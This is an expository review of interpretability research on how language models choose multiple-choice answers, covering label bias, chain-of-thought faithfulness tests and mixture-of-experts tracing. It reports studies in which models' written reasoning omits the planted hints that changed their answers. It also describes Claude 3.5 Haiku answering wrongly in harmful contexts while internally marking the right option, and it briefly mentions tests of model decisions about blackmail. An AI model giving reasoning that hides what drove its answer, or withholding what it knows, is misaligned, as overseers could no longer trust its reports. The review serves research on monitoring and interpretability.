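Accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of questions and labels and fell by 1.3 points in the other, digits on the middle-school questions. The gap shrank mainly because the model got better with Roman numerals, but it remained above ten points on both parts of RACE.

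Yang and colleagues estimated the average outputs from the same benchmarks and label sets, so the edit may work less well with other labels. They tested it in detail only on Llama 2 7B. Training can address binding failure more directly. One training method, PIF, pairs wrong option texts with every possible label and trains the model to reject these combinations.

In Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model for images and text, Rosenthal and colleagues found four heads that were among the ten most selective with every set of labels they tried. These heads still favored one option more clearly with some labels than with others. Changing the labels can therefore weaken the signal without moving it to other heads.

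### Larger models

Researchers tested the edits described so far mostly on models with about seven billion parameters or fewer. A later version of the study by Tulchinskii and colleagues covers 24 models with up to 72 billion. It reports that heads in the middle layers often favor the correct option and that later layers tend to override them. Some of these heads also favor certain options regardless of the question, and their preferences partly match the model's overall bias. Bias can therefore arise while the model is selecting an option, before other heads fetch the label.

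*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models and model versions, including one with 72 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. Like *Bits or permutations?*, it separated how often the chosen option changes when the options are reordered from how strongly the changing answers favor particular letters.

The two measures seem to have different causes. The model's choices changed mostly on questions where its two leading options were close in probability, which suggests uncertainty. The changing answers mostly favored letters that the model gave extra probability regardless of which option they labeled, as would happen if a value vector added a constant amount to their scores.

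Different remedies also affected different measures:

| Remedy | Main effect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the model's prior for each letter, as PriDe does | The changing answers spread more evenly over the letters | Almost as many choices still change with the order |
| Combine the probabilities from an order and its reverse | About a third fewer questions have a changing choice | Some choices become stable but wrong |

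Each remedy roughly halved the variation in accuracy between letters. An evaluator who reported only that variation would think the remedies equivalent. To check the first remedy, Ok and colleagues assigned the estimated priors to the wrong letters, which made the answers less evenly spread instead of more.

Their method uses only the probabilities of the letters, so it can't show which components produce the preference in these models. They also leave open whether uncertainty inside the model causes its choices to change.

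### Claude 3.5 Haiku with harmful context

A model may also mark the right option but answer wrongly because of the context. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 two-option questions. Without added context, the model answered them all correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model answered 62 questions correctly (48.1 per cent).

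The researchers used the correct-answer feature to infer which option the model represented as right. The harmful context weakened the feature overall, but it was still stronger at the right option on 120 of the 129 questions (about 93 per cent). The model answered only 62 questions correctly, so the feature must have been stronger at the right option on at least 58 of the 67 it got wrong. Lack of knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for most of these errors.

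Goel and colleagues found that the attention heads that normally attend to the right option now gave both options similar attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one. The problem therefore arose before any later layer could have reversed a right answer fetched by these heads.

The cause they propose is a competition within the attention scores. As in the World War II question, the correct-answer feature and a feature for having to answer a multiple-choice question together raise the score of the right option. In a harmful context, features that detect harm are active in the keys, and a feature for refusing and offering an alternative is active in the query. This pair lowers the score. Here is an invented example in which the harm features are active at the right option:

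| Contribution to the attention score | Right option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and need to answer | 3.0 | 0 |
| Harm and refusal | −3.2 | 0 |
| Total | −0.2 | 0 |

The second row reduces the correct option's share of the head's attention to the two options from about 95 per cent to about 45 per cent, although the correct-answer feature is just as strong.

The measured interactions fit this account. The interaction score for the harm and refusal features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for randomly chosen pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the feature that marks the correct answer, so it doesn't directly suppress that feature.

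Weakening only the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent, which is evidence that this feature causes the wrong answers. The measurements above don't prove this on their own. The 93 per cent accuracy is separate from the 93 per cent of cases in which the correct-answer feature favored the right option.

The results were more mixed for the harm feature that the researchers had identified. Weakening it at the right option did not consistently restore the right answers, but strengthening it at the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may represent harm through several features, in which case weakening one would not be enough. Their features also leave part of the internal states unexplained.

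The base model scored 100 per cent even with the harmful statements, so its later training must have made a difference. The researchers don't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended one the base model already had. They call the results preliminary and ask readers to treat them like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### The same answers from outside

An observer who saw only Haiku's answers in the harmful context would have little reason to suspect that the model was withholding what it knew. Haiku answered 62 of 129 two-option questions correctly, close to the 64 or 65 expected from guessing, so the observer might conclude that it didn't know the subject.

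Asking the same questions without the harmful statement would test whether the model has the knowledge and can match options to labels in this format. Guessing can't explain 129 right answers out of 129, so that score would establish both, and the observer could then attribute the fall in accuracy to the added statement. Adding harmless statements of similar length instead would show whether the harmful content matters or any extra text has the same effect.

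Reversing the options would also help explain the error. If the model kept choosing the same letter, the statement might have made it rely on a preference for a label or position. If it kept choosing the same wrong option, a fixed preference of that kind could not be the cause.

A model that identified the right answer and always gave the other one would score zero, so the score of 48.1 per cent is also evidence against that explanation. The score could come from near-random choices on every question or from consistently wrong answers on about half of them. Repeating each question would distinguish these cases, but it wouldn't show whether the model still marked the right option internally when it answered wrongly, or whether the error arose in the attention heads or in a later layer.

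## Answers that follow written reasoning

Most internal analyses so far concern models that output a label straight after the prompt. Reasoning models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. The median length of their reasoning ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens.

If the reasoning about the corn question ends with "so the answer is B", a head at the final position only has to attend to that B and copy it. Patching the final position would find the heads that copy it, but it wouldn't show why the model wrote "B" in its reasoning. The model may have settled on yellow before it wrote anything, at one sentence, or gradually.

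### Planting a hint

One text-only test adds a hint to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. According to Young, Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They biased prompts in several ways, such as by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' answers shifted but their explanations left out the cause. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint on questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

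Young used the same six categories on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. If the answer changed to that option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint openly. These are the results for the five hints that add text:

| Content of the hint | Answers that changed to the hinted option | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
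|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer a grading program expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of the hints that changed its answer, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model version and the judging criteria may also have differed. The rate can depend heavily on the judge. For the professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent with a second classifier that accepted certain keywords as an acknowledgment.

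Some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the target option to first place, yet the answer changed to that option 186 times, in about 3 per cent of runs. If as many of the 650 changes in the first row were unrelated to the supposed earlier answer, there was no influence to mention in the reasoning for those cases. Excluding them would raise the rate at which the reasoning mentions the hint from 35.5 to at most about 50 per cent.

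*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without hints.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. They sampled many responses per question and estimated how often at least one of 16 responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma 3 4B was close to 90 per cent. It stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models, and for two subtler kinds of hint it barely rose with more samples.

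The figure for Gemma overstates how often a reader would find the hint mentioned. A model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its responses would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 90 per cent of the time, but someone who reads a single response would usually find no mention. The model that judged the responses was also unreliable, since only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real.

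Their stronger evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted option given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint:

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 without any hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the hint but inserting the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects in all three small models they tested, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint, so the written reasoning helped produce the answer.

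In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) traced this influence sentence by sentence in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose 40 MMLU problems on which a hint clearly worked and, for each, one response that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30 per cent less often. A reader would see ordinary steps, each slightly more favorable to the hinted option.

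### Cutting the reasoning short

Another test stops the reasoning early and asks for the answer at once. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter model this way on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning, which averaged four sentences, after each sentence and counted how often the answer matched the one given after the full reasoning. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with more than 60 per cent on algebra problems.

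The following invented truncation curves give the percentage of samples that match the final answer:

| Share of the reasoning included | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 60 | 85 | 90 | 100 |
| Algebra | 30 | 35 | 50 | 100 |

The last value is always 100 because it compares the final answer with itself. The area above each curve summarizes how much the reasoning mattered. For general knowledge, agreement averages 72.5 per cent over the first quarter, 87.5 over the second and 95 over the last half. The weighted average is 87.5 per cent, so the area is 0.125. The area for algebra is about 0.44. Lanham and colleagues measured similar areas, 0.12 for MMLU and 0.44 for algebra.

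The curve for general knowledge nearly levels off after a quarter of the text. It is tempting to conclude that the model had made its choice by then and that the rest was decoration, but other explanations would produce the same curve:

| Possible cause of the early plateau | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| The answer is settled, and later text has no effect | Put a mistake in the later text, which should leave the answer unchanged |
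| The later text checks the answer and finds no error | Put a mistake in the later text, which should often change the answer |
| Easy questions settle early and hard ones late | Draw a separate curve for each question |
| A forced guess and full reasoning reach the same answer by different routes | Replace the full reasoning with a wrong argument and see which route decides |

Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model write a new ending. The area was larger than with truncation on all eight datasets, rising to 0.21 for MMLU. Some of the increase may come from sampling a new ending, but the answers seem to depend on the written reasoning more than truncation alone suggests.

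The test is also unreliable for judging individual responses. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared its results with labels of whether each response was faithful, for four models on logic questions. Agreement ranged from −14.6 to 12.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

Early answers can still be informative across many questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model that had to answer immediately gave its usual answer on 67 per cent of test questions. Full reasoning outperformed these forced answers by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in its training. Reasoning mainly increased the model's confidence in its leading candidate.

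### Continuing from a chosen sentence

Forcing an answer stops the model before it can carry out a plan, so Bogdan, Macar and colleagues let the model continue in *Thought Anchors* (2025). They used the same distilled model on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one right and one wrong response to each. For every sentence in these responses, they compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those from continuations in which the model had written something different in its place.

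One problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal. Its chance of eventually answering 19 then rises sharply, although it hasn't yet done the calculation. Forcing the model to answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance.

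Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the largest effects on the final answer. When the model had to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effects. Both results make sense, because a calculation supplies the number needed for an immediate answer, while the earlier plan leads the model to do the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences "thought anchors".

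The replacement sentences should be ones the model might plausibly write. In Macar and colleagues' tests of decisions about blackmail, handwritten insertions had little effect, while sentences sampled from the model could change its decisions substantially. The mistakes in the 2023 experiment came from another model, so its results may also understate how much the reasoning matters. Sampling takes a lot of computation, however, because the average response had about 144 sentences, and 100 continuations from each would take 14,400 runs.

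### Predicting the answer from internal states

With access to internal states, an analyst can look for the answer before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on five instruction-tuned models with up to nine billion parameters. The probes read the colon after "Let's think step by step" and predicted which of two answers the model would eventually give. The order of the options varied, so the target was the content of the answer and not its letter. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

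| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge social behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge a sports statement | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Check a logical conclusion | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe worked best where the model gained little from reasoning. Adding the probe's direction to the model's internal states changed many answers. In one case, the model then justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

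Cox and colleagues applied these edits at every token the model wrote after the colon, so the edits don't prove that the state at the colon determined the answer. Their text experiments also show that an early answer can still change. Replacing the reasoning with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. In a reasoning model, adding the probe's direction changed few answers.

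*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each step, the researchers compared a probe, a forced answer and another language model's judgment of whether the text revealed a final answer. Ordinary probes on one token did little better than chance, so the researchers trained probes that combine the states at all the tokens so far.

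On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before it was clear from the text. In 215 of 522 responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 per cent or higher throughout. On the hardest GPQA questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The contrast between easy and hard questions was smaller for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing out its reasoning after its answer can already be predicted. But the answer can still change after a probe predicts it with confidence. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer based on Python 2, which would have been incorrect if the model had stopped there. The later reasoning recognised that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed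 to another option.

A model can also settle on an answer early and write it down early, so an early answer is not necessarily hidden. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often models committed early and how closely the timing of the internal answer matched that of the written one. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between these two measures was only 0.05.

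Other probes predict whether the answer will be right rather than which answer the model will give. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that they can do this within the first few reasoning tokens. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cautions that the direction a probe uses may not be the best one for changing the outcome.

### Tracing attention back to a sentence

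Bogdan and colleagues also looked for sentences that attract attention from the rest of the reasoning. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly those that plan, express doubt or check a result. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too, with a correlation of 0.67. The sentences they attended to also tended to have larger effects when resampled, but that correlation was only 0.22.

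The researchers tested for an effect directly by blocking all attention from later tokens to one sentence and measuring how the later tokens' probabilities changed. The results agreed weakly with resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The two methods need not agree more closely, because blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects. Like zeroing a head, blocking attention can disturb the model in unnatural ways.

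For a multiple-choice question, an analyst could block only the final position's attention to the sentence that states the conclusion. If the model then no longer gave the right label, this would be evidence that it had been copying its answer from that sentence. To find out why the model reached that conclusion, the analyst would have to repeat the test, this time blocking attention from the conclusion to earlier sentences.

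### When the observer sees only a summary

Some of these tests fail if the provider returns a summary instead of the original reasoning:

| Test | What an observer can still do with a summary |
|---|---|
| Planted hint | Measure whether the hint changes the answer, but not whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Truncation | Compare an immediate answer with the final one, if the interface allows both |
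| Resampling or moving sentences | Nothing equivalent, because both require the original text |
| Probes and attention | Nothing, because both require internal states |

If a summary omits the hint, either the model or the summarizer may have left it out. Young's results show how much a second text can omit, although they compare the reasoning with the answers shown to users, not with summaries. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so an observer who saw only its answers would have concluded that it never acknowledged a hint.

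An observer could paste part of the summary into a new prompt and ask for an answer, but the resulting curve would show how the model responds to the summary, which may state a conclusion earlier or later than the original reasoning did. Even an observer who can switch reasoning off gets only the two ends of the original truncation curve, which are the answers with no reasoning and with full reasoning.

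## Tracing an answer through a mixture-of-experts model

Boppana and colleagues probed the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, which are both mixture-of-experts models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that, on one leaderboard, the ten highest-ranked models with a published architecture all had this design. To trace an answer through such a model, an analyst has to find out which experts processed each token and how much each expert added to the label's score.

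### The router and its weights

In the usual design, routing affects only the feed-forward part of a layer. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) also describes a variant with an extra expert that processes every token.

The router multiplies the state $x$ at a token by a matrix $W_r$, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the set $T$, and turns their scores into routing weights $g_i$. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer adds $y$ to the residual stream:

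$$s = W_r x, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here the weights add up to 1, because the softmax covers only the chosen experts. Other models apply softmax to all the experts before choosing, so the chosen weights add up to less than 1. If an analyst removes an expert and has the model recompute the weights, the remaining weights grow in the first version but stay the same in the second.

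### Splitting the credit between experts

Since the layer's output is a sum, direct logit attribution (splitting a final logit into the amounts that each component adds) also works for single experts. The contribution of expert $i$ to B's lead over A is:

$$c_i = g_i\, \frac{(u_{\text{B}} - u_{\text{A}}) \cdot E_i(x)}{r}$$

As before, $u_{\text{A}}$ and $u_{\text{B}}$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two labels, and $r$ is the final rescaling factor. Suppose the router gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4. At full weight, the first would raise B's lead by 1.5 and the second would lower it by 0.5. They therefore contribute 0.9 and −0.2, so the layer adds 0.7 to B's lead, which roughly doubles B's probability relative to A's.

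In an ordinary model, the analyst would see only the total of 0.7. In a mixture-of-experts model, the analyst can also see which experts produced it. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers with 128 experts each and uses eight per layer, so 384 of its 6,144 experts process the final token. The other 5,760 add exactly zero at that position, though they may have processed earlier tokens that the attention heads use.

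Gemma 4 also rescales the combined output of its experts, so holding $r$ fixed, as in an ordinary model, isn't enough to make the split exact (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*).

An expert with a large routing weight may still contribute little, because its output can be close to zero. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) makes this point and therefore measures an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. For answer selection, $c_i$ is more useful, because a long output may raise all four labels equally.

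### Fixed and free routing

Activation patching is harder to interpret in these models because a patch at one layer changes the input to every later router, which may then select different experts. An analyst can allow this (free routing) or force the later layers to use the experts from the original run (fixed routing). Free routing measures the patch's effect on the model as it normally runs, including any change of experts, while fixed routing measures the effect when the original experts process the changed inputs.

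Even a small change can matter if two experts have similar scores. In this invented example, the router keeps two of three experts. At full weight, they shift B's lead over A by 1.5, −0.5 and −3, and their scores are 2.40, 2.00 and 1.95. A patch at an earlier layer then lowers the second score from 2.00 to 1.90:

| Run | Experts used | Weights | Change in B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First and second | 0.60 and 0.40 | +0.70 |
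| Patched, fixed routing | First and second | 0.62 and 0.38 | +0.74 |
| Patched, free routing | First and third | 0.61 and 0.39 | −0.25 |

The patch hardly changes anything when routing is fixed, but when routing is free, the third expert replaces the second and the layer now favors A. The switch only required the patch to put the third expert's routing score above the second's, so the patch may have had nothing to do with the options' content.

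Fixed routing can mean two things, and their results are not interchangeable. The fixed runs in the table keep the same experts but recompute their weights. An analyst could also keep the original weights, which in this example would leave B's lead at exactly 0.70.

### Swapping experts on exam questions

Few studies look inside mixture-of-experts models while they answer multiple-choice questions. The closest is by Xu and colleagues, who ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B on 158 questions from three difficult benchmarks. Both models use eight experts per layer, chosen from 256 in Qwen and 128 in Gemma.

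At the last token of the prompt, Xu and colleagues replaced one active expert with an inactive one in up to three chosen layers. They then measured the change in the right label's lead over its strongest rival. On 24 of the questions, they ran 32 combinations of two or three swaps with both free and fixed routing in the other layers:

| Measurement | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations that changed the experts in another layer | 91.5% | 83.5% |
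| Average size of the effect, free routing | 0.108 | 0.401 |
| Average size of the effect, fixed routing | 0.098 | 0.372 |
| Average difference between the two effects of the same combination | 0.058 | 0.123 |

The choice between free and fixed routing matters more than the second and third rows suggest. In the last row, the two effects for a given combination in Qwen differed by more than half the size of a typical effect. The changes in routing made some effects larger and others smaller, so much of the difference disappeared in the average. Xu and colleagues also warn against treating the ratio of the averages as the share of an effect that doesn't depend on routing.

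Changes in routing also make gradient-based predictions less accurate. Analysts often use these predictions to estimate the effect of a patch without running it. Xu and colleagues tested a method that moves from the original expert's output to the replacement's in five steps and uses first and second derivatives at each step. For Qwen, its average error was 0.055 with free routing and 0.0002 with fixed routing. Taking 20 steps instead of five made practically no difference.

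More steps don't help because the answer score can jump wherever the routing changes. Let $f(t)$ be the right label's lead after a share $t$ of the swap, and let $\tau_j$ be the points at which a later router switches experts:

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\, dt + \sum_j \left[ f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-) \right]$$

The derivatives give the integral but not the jumps in the second term, however closely the analyst spaces the steps. Xu and colleagues developed a correction that estimates which experts the later routers will choose. It reduced the error by 60 to 63 per cent on the three sets of questions given to Qwen and by 22 to 47 per cent on those given to Gemma.

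For now, running the swaps is a better choice than using the correction. Running all 32 combinations on Qwen took about two seconds per question, while the correction needed about 67 seconds of preparation and 44 seconds for derivatives. The correction's advantage was also much smaller when the models ran with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers.

Xu and colleagues also measured each swap alone and summed the effects, but the sums identified only 69 per cent of Qwen's five most influential combinations and 77 per cent of Gemma's. Testing experts one at a time can therefore miss groups that matter together.

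The effects were modest. A change of 0.108 in the lead multiplies the right label's probability relative to its rival's by about 1.11, and a change of 0.401 multiplies it by about 1.49. Such changes would reverse only fairly close decisions, and the study didn't count how many answers changed. It also swapped experts only at the last token, so it can't show whether experts at the option's own position help the model identify yellow as the right answer.

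### Busy experts and influential experts

The experts that a router picks most often are easy to identify, but the model may not need them. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) removed the experts that models used most for particular kinds of fact, then measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word always comes first. For capital cities, Mixtral still scored 1.0 without its five most-used experts and 0.93 without its top ten. Qwen1.5-MoE scored 0.68 without its top five and 0.40 without its top ten. Frequency of use is therefore a better guide to an expert's importance in some models than in others.

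Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used patching to look for individual experts that matter. Their prompts asked for facts, such as where a road is located. They added noise to the vectors for the subject, which lowered the right word's lead over a wrong one. They then restored either the combined output of all the experts in a layer or the contribution of one expert, always at the last token. These are the average gains in the right word's lead, on 128 facts per model that they had not used to choose the layer and expert:

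| Restored part | Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Mixtral 8x7B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| All experts in the layer | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| The selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |
| The selected expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.400 | −0.175 |

In Qwen, one expert accounted for about half of the layer's effect, much more than the other active experts. In Mixtral, the selected expert had a smaller effect than the other active one. The pair of experts the router chose did better than other pairs by 0.303 on average. Restoring a whole layer can therefore succeed even when no single expert is responsible.

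Restoring the expert in Qwen never returned the right word to first place. Lu and colleagues also kept the routing strictly fixed. They did not recompute the other weights or let the router pick a replacement, so removing the same expert during normal use could have a different effect.

The choice of experts seems to matter more than their exact weights. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this in a model with eight active experts per layer by measuring perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Keeping the chosen experts but discarding their weights raised perplexity by 49.7 per cent. Sampling the experts from the router's probabilities instead of taking the top eight raised it by 310 per cent, and choosing them at random raised it by 1,667 per cent. A list of the active experts is therefore more informative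 than a set of weights alone.

The router may not always make the best choice. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) explains that training measures the loss only for the route the model took. The router therefore gets no direct signal about whether an expert it left out would have done better. A wrong answer could come from poor routing, even if another expert in the same layer would have favored the right label.

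### What an expert specializes in

Researchers disagree about whether subject labels accurately describe experts, such as calling one a "chemistry expert" because it adds 0.9 to B's lead on a chemistry question.

Herbst and colleagues argue that whole experts are fairly easy to interpret. They first compared neurons, the individual numbers inside a feed-forward block, in 12 models. They used probes to recognize 58 concepts from one to 64 neurons. A single neuron was often nearly enough in experts, while probes on ordinary feed-forward layers usually needed more. Individual neurons matched single concepts more closely in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

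A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for each expert in selected layers of three models. It used 20 texts in which the expert's weighted output was largest and the words the expert promoted most. A second model used the label to tell ten texts where the expert was active from ten where it wasn't. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts mostly perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than cover broad subjects such as biology.

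The researchers checked 30 expert labels from OLMoE, a model with 64 experts per layer, by writing sentences in which the labelled expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest direct contributors to that word in its layer. This is a weak test because OLMoE activates only eight experts per token and the rest contribute nothing, so any active expert with a positive contribution would be in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 per cent of the time, which is less than the 87.5 per cent expected from choosing eight of 64 at random. The more useful finding is that the router consistently chose the expert on sentences that matched its label.

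*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues that one expert serves many unrelated narrow domains. Text contains far more of these domains than a layer has experts, so several must share an expert. Unrelated domains can share one with little interference because they rarely appear together. Training also usually rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly across experts, which can push tokens from a single text to different experts.

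To test their hypothesis, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features from gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and sorted them into about 50 clusters by meaning. The features should all fall into one cluster if the expert had a single domain, and into about 16.6 clusters if they had nothing in common. In the one late layer measured in each model, they fell into an average of 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE.

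These figures are closer to a random mixture than to a single subject, but the prediction of exactly one cluster is too strict. With 50 clusters, anatomy and diseases could easily be separated, so even a purely medical expert might occupy several. It is harder to explain in this way why one expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and C++ and to spices and herbs.

Lasy and colleagues also had a language model write explanations from these features, and compared them with other ways of explaining the routing. The figures are average F1 scores for predicting whether an expert was active:

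| Basis of the explanation | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| The texts with the expert's strongest output, as in Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The scores in the second row are far below the 0.8 that Herbst and colleagues report, mainly because the tests differ. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive texts, so a scorer that always answered "active" would get 0.67. Lasy and colleagues made only 15 per cent of the texts active, which lowers that baseline to 0.26. They also didn't restrict the test to the expert's strongest examples, and their scorer required a closer match to the explanation.

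The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert could contain one clean neuron for spices and another for preprocessor directives, and Lasy and colleagues accept that an expert's contents may be cleaner than the routing. If the texts that produce the expert's strongest output all came from one of these domains, a label based on them would miss the other. An analyst can't learn much from either kind of label about what the expert does at the final colon of a multiple-choice prompt. To find out, the analyst would have to measure the expert's contributions to A, B, C and D over many questions.

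Ye and colleagues propose studying a token's expert path, the sequence of experts it passes through, rather than single experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes different paths in Python code, before a list and in a clock time. In the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path often had related meanings, even in different languages. The letter A might likewise follow one path as an answer label and another as an English article, although Ye and colleagues didn't test this. If it does, the path could help separate two uses that GPT-2's value vectors seem to mix.

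Another possibility is that routing follows patterns that have no human name. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect the router's groupings to match human standards unless training includes an explicit objective to make them match.

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) tested whether the path affects the output. They raised the router's scores for chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B without editing the token's state. When they moved a colon in Python code onto the path for clock times, the share of digits in the generated text rose from 9 to 79 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when they used a random path.

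Topics were harder to change. English religious words were 7.1 times as likely with a path taken from Chinese words about religion as with a random path, but their total probability was still below 1 per cent and the generated text hardly changed.

Athmaram and colleagues also varied the weights of the chosen experts. At a weight of 0.42, close to what a top expert normally gets, the religion experts made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unedited model. At 0.125, the effect disappeared. Other experts that the router used equally often did not reproduce the increase. As in the layer equation, the expert determines the direction of the effect, while the weight determines its size.

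### Damage to heads and neurons

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, compared how OLMoE and an ordinary model, OLMo-7B, store facts. They scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the right word $w$:

$$I = \log p(w \mid x + g\,m\,v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's output vector, $m$ is how strongly the neuron responds and $g$ is the routing weight of its expert. In an ordinary model, $g$ is 1. They applied a similar score to attention and then disabled the most important parts. The table shows the average relative fall in the share of prompts for which the right word was among the model's ten most likely:

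| Disabled part | OLMoE | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.46% |
| The ten most important heads | 9.44% | 50.43% |
| The top 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons | 35.47% | 96.19% |

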